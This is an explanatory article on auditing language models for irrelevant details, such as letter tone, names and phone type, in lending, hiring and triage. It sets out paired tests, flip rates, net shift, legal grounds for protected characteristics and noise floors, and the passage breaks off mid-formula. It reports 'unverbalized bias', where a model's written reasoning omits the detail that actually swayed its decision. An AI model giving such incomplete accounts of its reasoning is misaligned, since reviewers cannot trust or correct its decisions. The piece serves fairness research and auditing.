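# Language models and irrelevant details in decisions about people

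## What it means for a model to act on an irrelevant detail

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate text in response to a prompt. Organizations use them to screen job applicants, assess loans, sort patients and settle complaints. A model that reads a whole application can respond to any part of it, including details irrelevant to its merits, such as the order of the files, the spelling of a name or the tone of a letter.

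*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of synthetic loan applications. The applicant earns $197,930 a year, has a credit score of 743 and wants to borrow $73,937 for a vacation. He writes "I've been pretty good about handling my money" in one version and "I have been diligently managing my finances" in the other. Google's Gemma 3 27B rejected the informal version and approved the formal one. In its reasoning for the rejection, the vacation is a serious warning sign, while in its reasoning for the approval, the vacation is a discretionary expense outweighed by the applicant's finances.

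The formal version also mentions the applicant's family, which may explain some of the difference between the answers. But the income, the score and the sum are the same in both versions, and a lender would have trouble justifying both answers.

### The terms

A *consequential judgment* is a decision about a person that affects something important in their life, such as whether a bank lends to them. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose main duties start on January 1, 2027, defines a "consequential decision" by its subject: education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. A model's output counts under the bill if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking candidates whom a recruiter then reviews. California's rules start on the same day and use the term "significant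 decision." According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they leave out insurance and public benefits and cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making.

The Colorado law excludes routine customer service triage, so it probably does not cover a system that only routes a bank customer's complaint. It is less clear whether the law covers a system that decides if the customer gets money back. Both systems can respond to irrelevant details, and a tester would examine them in the same way.

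A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, that the law forbids certain decisions to depend on. For example, a lender may not refuse a loan because the applicant is a woman. An *incidental attribute* is a detail of a case or its presentation that has no proper bearing on the decision and is not on any list of protected characteristics. The tone of the vacation letter is an incidental attribute if the lender is trying to judge whether the applicant will repay.

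A *proxy* is a detail that stands in for another characteristic because the two are correlated. First names are the usual example. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave models identical resumes under different names, so only the name indicated the candidate's gender.

The same detail can be both an incidental attribute and a proxy. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, an audit of systems that decide consumer complaints, Priest (2026) points out that vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness vary with age, education and social status. A model that marks down informal writing may therefore mark down younger or less educated people, even if the form has no box for age or schooling. A file's place in the pile is a proxy for surname if the pile is alphabetical, but it isn't a proxy for anything if the order is random.

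### How a detail reaches the decision

A conventional credit-scoring formula has a slot for income and a slot for debt. Tone cannot affect the score because there is nowhere to enter it. A language model has no such slots. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. *Context Collapse* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over such sequences, which most models build up one token at a time:

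$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. To get a decision, the lender's software joins its instructions and the application into one text and requests an answer that ends in a fixed form, such as "Final Decision: APPROVE." The outcome then depends on how probable "APPROVE" is compared with "REJECT," given the instructions, the application and whatever the model has written so far. The salary figure and the word "diligently" are both part of that preceding text, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

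The usual design of these models also has no built-in way to mark which sentences in an applicant's letter are evidence. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) notes that current architectures don't even mark the coarser boundary between instructions and data. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers, and that list is the same whether the token comes from the bank's instructions or the applicant's letter. Developers can add headings or special markers, but these are more tokens in the same stream, and the model has to learn what to do with them.

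This explains how tone can affect a decision. The usual explanation for the direction of the effect is training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. If certain names often appear near certain jobs in that text, or polished prose near successful applications, a model that predicts well will pick up the connection, whether or not it is a good basis for a decision. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports that when researchers changed only the first name in a biography, the model tended to misclassify a pastor with a strongly feminine name and a dietitian with a masculine one.

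Any token in the input can influence a language model's answer, because of how the models work. There is also direct evidence for one intermediate step, in which a detail changes how the model internally represents the person. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on sentences typical of an expert and on sentences typical of a beginner. The difference between the two averages gives a direction inside the model, and a new input's position along it serves as an expertise score. Changing only demographic information in the prompt changed the score. When they shifted the activity along that direction, the model's hiring answers changed too.

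In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) neutralized the directions in the models' activations that correlated with race and gender, and the gaps in hiring decisions shrank. Their experiment and Fuentes and Mueller's both concern demographic cues, and Fuentes and Mueller used fairly small models. Still, it is reasonable to guess that tone affects decisions through a similar mechanism. The guess is weaker for the order of the files, since order need not imply anything about the person.

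The link between particular training texts and a particular effect remains conjecture. Perhaps Gemma's training text included many careless borrowers who wrote casually, but Arcuschin and colleagues tested the model from the outside and say that tracing the exact cause would take a different kind of analysis. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for a science of how models change during training, argues that the field has no theory for predicting a model's behavior from the characteristics of its data. Researchers could pretrain the same model on two different bodies of text and compare the results, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) dismisses this experiment as costly and unrealistic.

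Pretraining text is probably not the only source of bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that part of the bias it measured was present after pretraining and that later training stages added to it. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed an open family of models, OLMo 3, through the stages after pretraining. Each stage made the models more likely to assume that an invented person was a woman. Someone who predicted the direction of a bias from old stereotypes on the web could easily be wrong.

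### Ten applications, two versions each

A tester can find out whether a detail matters without settling the question of origin. The basic tool is the *paired test*, also called counterfactual perturbation, in which the tester gives the model two versions of one case that differ only in the detail under study and compares the decisions. For example, a tester could prepare a formal and an informal version of each of ten loan applications and have two lending systems each decide all twenty texts.

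| Applications | System A, formal | System A, informal | System B, formal | System B, informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 4, 5 | approve | reject | approve | reject |
| 6, 7 | reject | approve | approve | reject |
| 8, 9, 10 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Total approved | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the two versions receive different decisions, in either direction. In both systems, applications 4, 5, 6 and 7 flip, so both have a flip rate of 40%. The *net shift* is the difference between the two versions' rates of favorable decisions. System B approves 70% of the formal versions and 30% of the informal ones, a net shift of 40 percentage points. System A approves 50% of each, so its net shift is zero.

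The arithmetic is short. Let $F$ be the number of applications that win approval only in the formal version, $I$ the number that win it only in the informal version, and $N$ the number of pairs:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{F + I}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{net shift} = \frac{F - I}{N}$$

An application that succeeds in both versions adds one to each total, so it doesn't affect the difference. System A has $F = 2$ and $I = 2$, which add up in the first formula and cancel in the second. System B has $F = 4$ and $I = 0$. The net shift is never larger than the flip rate, and the two are equal in size only when every flip goes the same way.

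An auditor who compared only approval rates would therefore pass System A, although the answer changed with the wording for four of its ten applicants. Priest makes this point about audits that measure only gaps between groups. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), which tests how models respond to attempts to influence them, counts flips case by case for the same reason.

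System B shows *profiling*, a consistent shift for or against the way a particular group of people writes or presents itself. It puts informal writers at a disadvantage, so groups in which informal writing is more common lose more often. System A shows *arbitrariness*, meaning that details that should not matter can change the decision about a person, but in no consistent direction. No group is disadvantaged overall, but applicant 4 still loses the loan by writing casually, and applicant 6 by writing formally.

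A system's decisions can flip in both directions and still favor one side overall. If three of ten decisions flip in favor of formal writing and one flips against it, the flip rate is 40% and the net shift is 20 points. Priest recommends reporting the flip rate and the net shift separately, and does not treat their relative size as a measure of which does more harm.

A net shift of zero does not prove that a system's decisions are arbitrary, however. Suppose applications 4 and 5 were for vacations and 6 and 7 for medical bills. System A might then have two consistent biases, one against casual requests for luxuries and one against formal letters about illness, which cancel in the total. Testing more cases of each kind would show whether it does. Ten pairs are too few to conclude that a system is arbitrary or that it is consistent. If the direction of each of System B's four flips were random,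 with both directions equally likely, all four would still go the same way one time in eight.

### Chance and written reasons

Some flips have nothing to do with the detail under test. A model usually generates text by sampling each token from its probabilities, so two runs on the same text can end differently. If a borderline application is approved on 70% of runs, two runs will give different decisions 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$). A setting called temperature controls how much the sampling varies. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but in practice some variation remains. When Priest ran GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, at temperature zero on identical complaints on different days, the decisions matched 97.2% of the time.

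The vacation loan example calls for the same caution because Arcuschin and colleagues collected one answer per version at a temperature of 0.7. The two answers could have differed by chance, though they found the same preference for formal writing across many applications. Testers can also run each version several times and take the majority answer.

Many systems have the model write out its reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before it answers. This text affects the answer, but it can leave out things that influenced the decision. Neither of the passages that Arcuschin and colleagues print from the vacation loan mentions tone. A loan officer who saw only the rejection would have found nothing odd in it, since a vacation is a discretionary expense and a cautious lender might refuse to fund one. The researchers use the term *unverbalized bias* for a detail that shifts a model's decisions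 but is not cited as a reason in its chain of thought. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

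## Deciding which details should not count

A paired test can show that a detail changes a model's decisions, but not whether it should. A lending model that approves more applicants when their incomes go up is working as intended. Before running any test, an auditor therefore has to decide which details should not matter and be able to defend that list to the people who built the system.

### A procedure for sorting the details

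Begin by writing down the question that the decision answers. "Will this applicant repay this loan?" is narrow enough to work with. "Is this a good applicant?" is not, because almost anything could count toward it. The auditor can then work through four steps:

1. List every detail that reaches the model. Take the list from the full prompt, not from the application form. The software may add a file name, a time stamp, the applicant's device or the file's position in a batch, and the letter itself has a length and a tone.
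2. Ask of each detail whether it is evidence of what the system is deciding. It is evidence if the auditor can say how it bears on this person's case. Income is evidence of repayment because the applicant will repay out of it.
3. If it is not evidence, ask whether it predicts the outcome anyway. Such a detail is usually a proxy for something else. Suppose the lender already knew that other thing. If the detail would then add nothing, it was only a stand-in.
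4. Ask whether it is reasonable to judge this person by it, even if it is evidence. A pregnancy is evidence that an employee will soon take leave, and an employer still may not reject her for it. It also matters whether the person could have known that the detail would count, and whether they had any control over it.

A detail should not count if it is neither evidence of the outcome nor a predictor of it, or if it fails the last step. The difficult cases are details that predict the outcome but are not evidence of it and break no obvious rule. Someone with authority over the system has to decide whether those details count and write down why.

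The answers depend on the decision as well as the detail:

| Detail | Decision | Evidence? | Predicts? | Reasonable to judge by it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Loan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Place in a shuffled pile | Any | No | No | No |
| Tone of the letter | Loan | No | Possibly | Doubtful |
| Tone of the letter | Job writing to customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phone type | Loan | No | Yes | Disputed |
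| Phone type | Which technician handles an app fault | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Auditors should decide which details are relevant before seeing any results. In the complaints audit, Priest first sorted the features of a complaint into three families. Delivery, which covers vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness, was irrelevant to the remedy. Structure, such as whether events appear in order, was relevant only to procedure. Content, such as the evidence cited and the severity of the harm, was relevant. Sorting the features first meant that nobody could later explain away an effect of politeness by deciding that politeness was relevant.

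### Phone type in a credit decision

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, give a well-documented example of a detail that predicts without being evidence. They analyzed 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture retailer between October 2015 and December 2016. The retailer shipped goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each purchase was in effect a short loan. A customer who ignored three reminders counted as a defaulter.

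The retailer recorded ten facts that customers revealed just by visiting the site and registering, including their device, operating system, email provider, hour of purchase, and whether they typed their name entirely in lower case. The researchers call these facts a digital footprint. Among customers with a credit score, 1.79% of orders from Android devices ended in default, compared with 1.07% of orders from iOS devices. That gap is about as large as the one between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile.

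Together, the ten facts predicted default slightly better than the credit score. Given one random customer who defaulted and one who paid, the credit score rated the defaulter as riskier 68.3% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the ten facts and 73.6% for a model that used both.

Phone type clearly predicts default, most likely because it reflects income. Berg and colleagues cite earlier research that found owning an iOS device to be one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of earners. If income is the whole explanation, a lender that asks for income doesn't also need to know the phone type. Berg and colleagues could not test this because they had no data on customers' finances. They did find that details less likely to reflect income, such as the hour of purchase, predicted default better as a set than details that cost money to change, such as the device. Income probably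 does not explain all of the digital footprint's predictive power, but it may explain most of the phone's.

There is a serious case for letting a lender use such details anyway. The retailer added the footprint to its existing checks in October 2015. On larger purchases, and for customers whom its basic credit check did not recognize, the default rate fell from 3.62% to 2.33%, while the share of customers allowed to pay later rose slightly, from 39.0% to 40.1%. Some people with low credit scores and good footprints gained credit, and some with middling scores and poor footprints lost it. For customers with no credit history, the retailer had previously relied on a score for the area where they lived. After the change, the default rate among the customers it accepted from this group fell from 11.65% to 6.44%. An auditor who rules out the phone should ask what the lender will use instead, since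 a neighborhood may be a closer proxy for ethnicity than a phone.

Still, a detail isn't legitimate to use just because it is predictive. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman point out in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that race and sex sometimes predict what an employer or lender wants to know, and that using them still wrongs people. The group's rate is also weak evidence about any one member, since customers paid for more than 98% of the Android orders. A customer can also switch phones without becoming more likely to pay.

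Berg and colleagues compare the digital footprint to the expensive suit that people once wore to visit the bank. They needed to wear the suit for only an afternoon, but someone who wanted a good footprint would have to buy an expensive device, pay for an email account and stop shopping at night. A conventional credit score at least rewards people for handling money carefully.

In the retailer's data, the footprint correlated only weakly with age, gender and postal region. An audit comparing men with women, or older with younger customers, would therefore probably find little wrong with it.

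A reasonable rule is that lenders should ignore phone type if they know the applicant's income, and ask for the income if they don't. The case for counting phone type is also weaker when a language model makes the decision. The retailer could check its predictions against its own record of defaults, but a language model given the phone type in a prompt usually has no such record, and nothing ensures that the weight it gives phone type matches how often people default.

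### English proficiency and prestige

A person's written English can be evidence in one decision and a proxy in another. It is evidence when the job is answering customers' emails in English. A warehouse job requires enough English to follow safety instructions, which is a different and lower standard. When a customer complains about a wrongly charged fee, their English has no bearing on whether the bank charged it. The reader still has to be able to follow what happened, which is probably why Priest treats the order of events differently from grammar.

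An auditor can first decide what level of English the task requires, then treat any difference above that level as irrelevant. The paired test would compare two applications that are both clear enough for the task, one of them with the small errors typical of someone writing in a second language.

Language proficiency also correlates with national origin, so it needs careful consideration at the last step, but not every language requirement is discriminatory. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) describes a complaint by members of Romania's Hungarian minority, who had to take more final school exams than ethnic Romanians and found the Romanian exams hard because they were not native speakers. The court found no violation because the extra burden was not excessive.

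Prestige is also difficult to judge because its value as evidence depends on what else is in the file. A file may contain a reference from a famous professor, a degree from a selective university or a report from a well-known hospital. A good reputation is evidence when the reader cannot check a claim and the source has a record of being right. It is worth much less when the reader can judge the work directly. Someone who can read a programmer's code learns little more from the name of the programmer's university. The degree may be useful evidence about a recent graduate, but it probably adds almost nothing after ten years of documented work.

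Prestige can also count against someone. Creel and Hellman imagine a system whose training data included a few graduates of Williams College, a selective American college, all rated as terrible employees. The system would then reject later Williams graduates because of chance in a small sample. A test of prestige should therefore check whether it helps or hurts a person when the rest of the file stays the same.

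### How much weight the evidence supports

Many details deserve some weight, but less than a model gives them. A yes-or-no list of details can't express that. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) developed a way to measure the difference.

The researchers simulated patients, so they knew exactly what every detail predicted. Each prompt described two patients by a set of numbers, and the model chose which one to prioritize. Some of the numbers always affected a patient's true risk. The others were proxies, whose values tended to be higher in one of two hidden groups. The researchers controlled how much the proxies contributed to risk, from nothing to about a third of the variation in risk. The prompt never mentioned the groups. In the main test, it included eighty example patients with their risk scores, from which the model could work out which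 numbers mattered.

To measure reliance, the researchers picked one patient in each pair as the target. They replaced the target's proxy values with the ones that patient would have had in the other group, and left everything else alone. The model saw every pair in both orders. Let $C_1$ be the share of these trials in which it chooses the target when the target has group 1's proxy values, and $C_0$ the share when the target has group 0's. Then

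$$\text{reliance} = C_1 - C_0$$

Presenting the two patients in both orders keeps a preference for whichever comes first from distorting the result. In paired tests, "reliance" means a net shift.

They then calculated the same quantity for a Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method that estimated a weight for each field from the same eighty examples. The verdict depends on the difference:

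$$\text{excess} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{reference}}$$

If the 95% interval for this difference lies entirely above zero, the model over-relies on the proxies, meaning it uses them more than the evidence supports, and if the interval lies entirely below zero, the model under-relies on them. An interval that includes zero is consistent with warranted use, but it can also result from testing too few cases. The researchers' second reference was the rule that generated the patients' true risk.

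When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance on them was zero. The language models relied on them anyway, by amounts that depended on how the prompt displayed the values. The table gives reliance in percentage points, with eighty examples in the prompt:

| Model | Plain numbers | Levels 1 to 4 | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
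| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

The last two columns contain identical information. The researchers cut each proxy into four bands, then labeled the bands either "level 1" to "level 4" or with unordered two-letter codes. All four models relied more on the proxy when its bands were labeled as levels, though for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. The models seem to treat a higher level as a sign of greater need, whether or not the examples support it. Wu and Xiao recommend swapping labels in the same way as an easy check on fields such as income bands and credit tiers.

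They also raised the predictive value of the proxies in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. For each point that the regression's reliance rose, reliance rose by only about 0.05 points across three of the models and by 0.28 points for GPT-5.6 Terra, which was measured twice because its answers varied so much between runs. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the evidence supported none and 21 when it supported 23. A plain paired test would have shown nearly the same effect in both cases, although the first was almost entirely over-reliance and the second was about right.

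Claude Sonnet 4.5 also relied too little on proxies that did predict risk. When the researchers renamed these proxies as neighborhood and occupation measures, keeping the same values and giving no examples in the prompt, the model's reliance was 9.6 to 12.1 points below what the true rule supported. Training may have made the model less likely to use social characteristics. The model may also have interpreted the names literally, since a high "community health index" suggests that a patient needs less help.

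A further test with real American hospital records shows how an average can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose which of two discharged patients to call first, and the researchers replaced a patient's type of insurance and source of admission with values typical of another racial group. On average, the model's choices moved by only 0.2 points. As a positive control, the researchers also changed the insurance from a private plan to Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, and made Medicaid predictive enough to justify a shift of 10.4 points. The model's choices moved by 40.3 points, which showed that it could respond strongly to the type of insurance.

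Checking accuracy would not have revealed these problems. In one condition, the models' reliance differed by as much as 16.7 points while their accuracy differed by about two points.

The method works only where someone knows how past cases turned out. A lender has records of defaults, but a complaints department has no independent record of what each customer deserved. Past outcomes can also reflect old prejudices. For example, a biased manager may have given unfair performance ratings. The method measures how much weight a detail should get as a predictor, but Wu and Xiao leave open whether using it is fair or lawful. The evidence could therefore support five points of reliance on a detail that, for reasons of fairness or law, should not count at all.

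### Closed and open legal lists

Whether it is reasonable to judge someone by a detail depends partly on the law. Some laws give a complete list of protected characteristics, while others list several and add a general category.

The European Union's employment directive has a closed list of protected grounds. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) reviews four judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice declined to extend it. In *Chacón Navas* (2006) the court refused to add sickness. In *Coleman* (2008) it repeated that the list is exhaustive. In *Kaltoft* (2014) it held that obesity counts only where it amounts to a disability. In *Parris* (2016) a man could not get a survivor's pension for his civil partner because they had not formed the partnership before he turned 60, although the law did not yet allow civil partnerships then. The court would not combine age and sexual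 orientation into a new ground. Wachter argues that, since those claims failed, dog owners and video gamers have little hope of being added to the list.

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination on an open list of grounds: "any ground such as" sex, race, language, religion, property and several others, "or other status." The European Court of Human Rights has accepted age, disability, sexual orientation, immigration status and employment status, among others, as "other status." According to the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, the characteristic need not be innate.

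An applicant with a cheap phone would face several obstacles in relying on Article 14. Gerards (2013), in *The Discrimination Grounds of Article 14 of the European Convention*, found two lines of judgments. One allowed complaints about almost any difference in treatment, while the other required a personal status or characteristic. Owning an Android phone would probably fail under the stricter line. Article 14 also applies only in connection with another Convention right, and an ordinary consumer loan may not involve one. Finally, the complaint would be against the state, for failing to prevent or punish what a private lender did.

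Protocol No. 12 to the Convention goes further and covers any right set out in law, but only 20 states have ratified it. Its explanatory report mentions private businesses that arbitrarily deny people work or services. The court has not yet applied the protocol to such a case.

For an auditor, closed and open lists differ mainly in what has to be argued. Under a closed list, the parties argue about whether the characteristic is on the list or is closely enough connected to one that is. Legally required bias audits typically start from such a list, and an auditor who does so may never consider the phone. Under an open list, once a court accepts the status, the parties argue about whether the difference in treatment has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. That is much closer to asking whether a detail is relevant and how much weight it deserves.

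### Groups that algorithms create

Wachter thinks the law should protect more groups than it does. Automated systems sort people into groups such as dog owners and gamblers, and use mouse movements or web traffic to form groups that no human could describe. Members of these groups have no legal claim unless their group corresponds to a protected one. She considers the usual reasons for protecting a group, including a history of oppression and characteristics that people cannot change, and concludes that they mostly do not apply to these new groups.

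One of those reasons is irrelevance, and her objection to it matters for any relevance test. Machine learning is used to find correlations that people would miss. If a system finds that people who like the color green repay their loans, liking green becomes relevant. In her words, "AI can make everything relevant," so a test that accepts any correlation would not exclude any details. Her objection defeats a procedure based only on whether a detail predicts the outcome, which is a good reason to distinguish evidence from prediction and to consider fairness as well.

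Wachter's own argument starts from the purpose of anti-discrimination law. She argues that the competing theories agree on protecting people's basic freedoms and their access to goods and services, so that they can plan their lives. For example, a student who knows that a university looks at grades can study. Such planning requires criteria that are stable, transparent, backed by evidence and ethically acceptable. Algorithmic groups undermine these conditions. Their criteria are opaque, vague and changeable, people do not know which group they are in or choose to join it, and society often has no concept for the group. Wachter calls this *artificial immutability*, because a person can no more escape such a group than change their ethnicity, and argues that the law should treat it like traditional immutability. Publishing the criteria would not be enough, because people could still lack control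 over them.

The argument about control fits the cheap phone and the informal letter quite well. An applicant can't know that writing "pretty good about handling my money" might get their loan refused. But lack of control isn't enough to exclude a detail, because patients can't control how ill they are and a hospital should still treat the sickest first. Control matters most for details that have already proved to be poor evidence.

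### Arbitrary rejections repeated at scale

Wachter's argument also needs a group. In a system whose flips go both ways and cancel out, there may be none, only individuals who lost because they wrote casually or because they wrote formally. Creel and Hellman ask whether these people have a complaint. Their argument has five premises:

1. A decision is arbitrary if the evidence suggests that the method behind it serves the decision-maker's own goals badly. One mistake does not make a method arbitrary, because every method makes some.
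2. A lender has no general duty to applicants to pursue its own profits efficiently. If one lender uses a silly criterion, it does not wrong the people it turns away.
3. When many organizations use the same system, or different systems trained on the same data, they tend to reject the same people.
4. Being shut out of a large share of jobs or loans limits a person's life so severely that it needs a justification.
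5. An arbitrary criterion provides none, since it does not even help the organization that uses it.

They conclude that arbitrary rejection across a whole market is wrong, even though each rejection by itself is not. Even a criterion that helps the organization may not be justified if it shuts people out on the same scale.

Many applicants would dispute the second premise. Creel and Hellman make exceptions for employers who have announced their criteria and for criminal justice. Wachter notes that public bodies have a duty not to act arbitrarily regardless. A patient in a public hospital or someone claiming benefits therefore does not need to show that the same thing happens everywhere.

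The third premise is a factual claim. Creel and Hellman cite a report that more than a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same screening product, HireVue. Wu and Xiao's results support the premise somewhat for language models, since four models from four companies all relied, in the same direction, on proxies that predicted nothing.

The argument also requires that the detail follow the person from one application to the next, as a writing style or the spelling of a name does. A person's place in a shuffled pile changes, so someone at the bottom today may be at the top tomorrow. Sensitivity to file order is still a fault, but it is less likely to shut the same person out everywhere.

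Creel and Hellman's remedy is to add randomness. Suppose two equally accurate models each find nine of the ten qualified candidates, but the first misses Alice and the second misses Juan. If every employer uses the first model, Alice never gets an interview. If software picks one of the two models at random for each decision, Alice and Juan each get interviews some of the time. Random selection would make a paired test harder to interpret, because two runs on the same file could differ simply because they used different models.

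### The comparison with human decision-makers

A common reply is that people are inconsistent too. Creel and Hellman agree, giving the example of a manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces. But they point out that a thousand managers have different quirks, while a single system applies the same ones to every candidate.

Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of qualified candidates for irrelevant reasons. If ten different managers make these mistakes independently, a qualified candidate who applies to all ten employers will get three such rejections on average, and the chance of getting ten is about six in a million. If all ten employers use one system that always gives the same answer about the same person, the average is still three, but 30% of qualified candidates are rejected by every employer and the rest by none.

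The real difference is smaller, because neither assumption quite holds. Managers share prejudices, so they reject some of the same people. Language models often choose their answers partly at random, and employers give them different instructions, so the models' rejections overlap less than the example assumes. Where a prejudice is already common among managers, replacing those managers with one model may change little.

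A tester can measure how people compare with models on a particular detail by giving human reviewers the same pairs of files. Wu and Xiao did not do this, and they say the omission affects how to read their results. If people also put too much weight on ordered levels, the display is partly at fault. Otherwise, training might correct the models.

The reply that human reviewers are also influenced by names can be a reason to prefer a model to the people it would replace, but it does not make the spelling of a name relevant to a job. To use this reply as a defense, an organization would need to know how often its own reviewers change their answers when only the name changes.

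## Building a paired test and reading its result

A paired test can measure how much a detail affects decisions when an auditor has decided it should not count. Running the test takes little more than copying each case and carefully editing the detail in the copy. Interpreting the result is harder, because a decision can also change by chance or because the edit altered something besides the detail.

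### Where the method comes from

Social scientists and government agencies have tested people in this way for at least fifty years, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues note in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers or landlords applications that differ only in a detail such as the name, and compare the replies. The best-known example, by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004), found that employers called back fictitious applicants with white-sounding names more often than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. Linguists use a similar design, the matched-guise study, in which one person records the same message in two accents or languages and listeners rate what they take to be two speakers.

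Computer scientists often link paired tests to counterfactual fairness, a definition that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. By this definition, a decision is fair if it would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. A paired test checks less than this. If a woman had been born a man, her first name would be different, but her school, jobs and hobbies might be too, and the definition relies on a causal model of how those things follow from sex. Swapping a word in a prompt tests only whether the decision depends on that word, as Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instability Floors*, a study of tests on medical systems.

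### The procedure

1. Choose real cases from the system's own work, including some that it approves, some that it rejects and some close to the line.
2. Write a second version of each case that differs in one detail. Send both versions with exactly the same instructions.
3. Have someone read a sample of the pairs to check that the relevant facts survived and that the detail really changed.
4. Add positive controls, such as pairs in which the applicant's income differs, to confirm that the test can detect an effect.
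5. Run each version several times to learn how often the decision changes when the text does not.
6. Add a paraphrase baseline, which is a third version of each case with harmless rewording of about the same extent as the edit.
7. Test whether the detail moved decisions more than the rewording did, and whether it moved them consistently in one direction.

The auditor should fix the number of cases, the list of tests and the smallest effect worth finding before seeing any results.

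### Preparing the pairs

When a test edits a real case, other details in the file can contradict the edit. Gaebler and colleagues started from 801 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and the transcript of a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. An applicant might mention a husband or quote a pupil who called her "Ms.", so the researchers changed titles and pronouns as well as names. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities and removed remarks that could reveal the original identity.

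The researchers then asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Without this check, an auditor who found no effect could not tell whether the model had disregarded race or had failed to infer it. The researchers also reworded their instructions by having a model translate them into another language and back. The models still gave moderately higher ratings to women and racial minorities. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, reports the same pattern in a later version of the study with 11 models.

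A decision is unlikely to flip if the model is nearly certain of it. Bellibatlu and colleagues had a model make six decisions about each of 16 invented patients, ten times each, and 75 of the 96 decisions came out the same way every time. A test of clear cases will therefore find few flips, whatever detail is changed, while borderline cases will produce more flips than the system's ordinary workload would. The auditor should report how the cases were chosen.

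Small mistakes in preparing a paired test can produce results that look like discrimination. In a pilot by the same researchers, one decision changed for three of four patients when the description became a Black woman on Medicaid, and again when it became a patient with limited English. The researchers then noticed that they had repeated the request for the reference patients with an added explanation, because the model had at first declined to answer. They discarded both results because the two sides of the comparison had received different prompts.

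*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports a similar error in a hiring test. In the raw figures, applicants with Black names scored 0.32 points lower under reworded instructions. But the two groups had been assigned different applications, and those with Black names already had weaker ratings, averaging 2.96 against 3.39. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the rewording was 0.01 points. Pairing prevents this error only if the analysis compares ratings within each pair.

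Automated edits also need checking. For *UNMASK* (2026), a human reviewer read 100 machine-edited texts that an automated check had already accepted. The edit had removed the intended feature in 98 of them, and the original label was still correct for 94. Style rewrites need a closer check because they change every sentence. Priest's instructions for these rewrites required the strength of each claim to stay the same.

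A positive control should be about as strong as the effect the auditor hopes to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to a set of medical rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08. The uncertainty range for the smaller disparity ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the analysis could not reliably distinguish a disparity that small from none. An auditor who had tried only the large disparity would have overestimated the test's sensitivity.

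### Variation between identical runs

The share of identical runs that disagree is called the noise floor. For the main model that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, it was 8.7%, but it ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. The model had no criteria for the drug decision, which may explain part of the variation. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor for the system and decision being tested.

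Setting the temperature to zero removed the disagreements in three of four models the researchers ran on their own computer. A model they reached through a commercial service still gave conflicting answers 2.3% of the time. Taking the majority of five answers reduced the main model's floor by 39%. But both methods change what the auditor is testing. If the deployed system samples one answer at its normal temperature, the test should do the same.

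The noise floor is also easy to misread. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the probabilities of approval for the two versions of a case, and average the floor over both versions. Then

$$\text{expected flip rate} = \text{noise floor} + \delta^2$$

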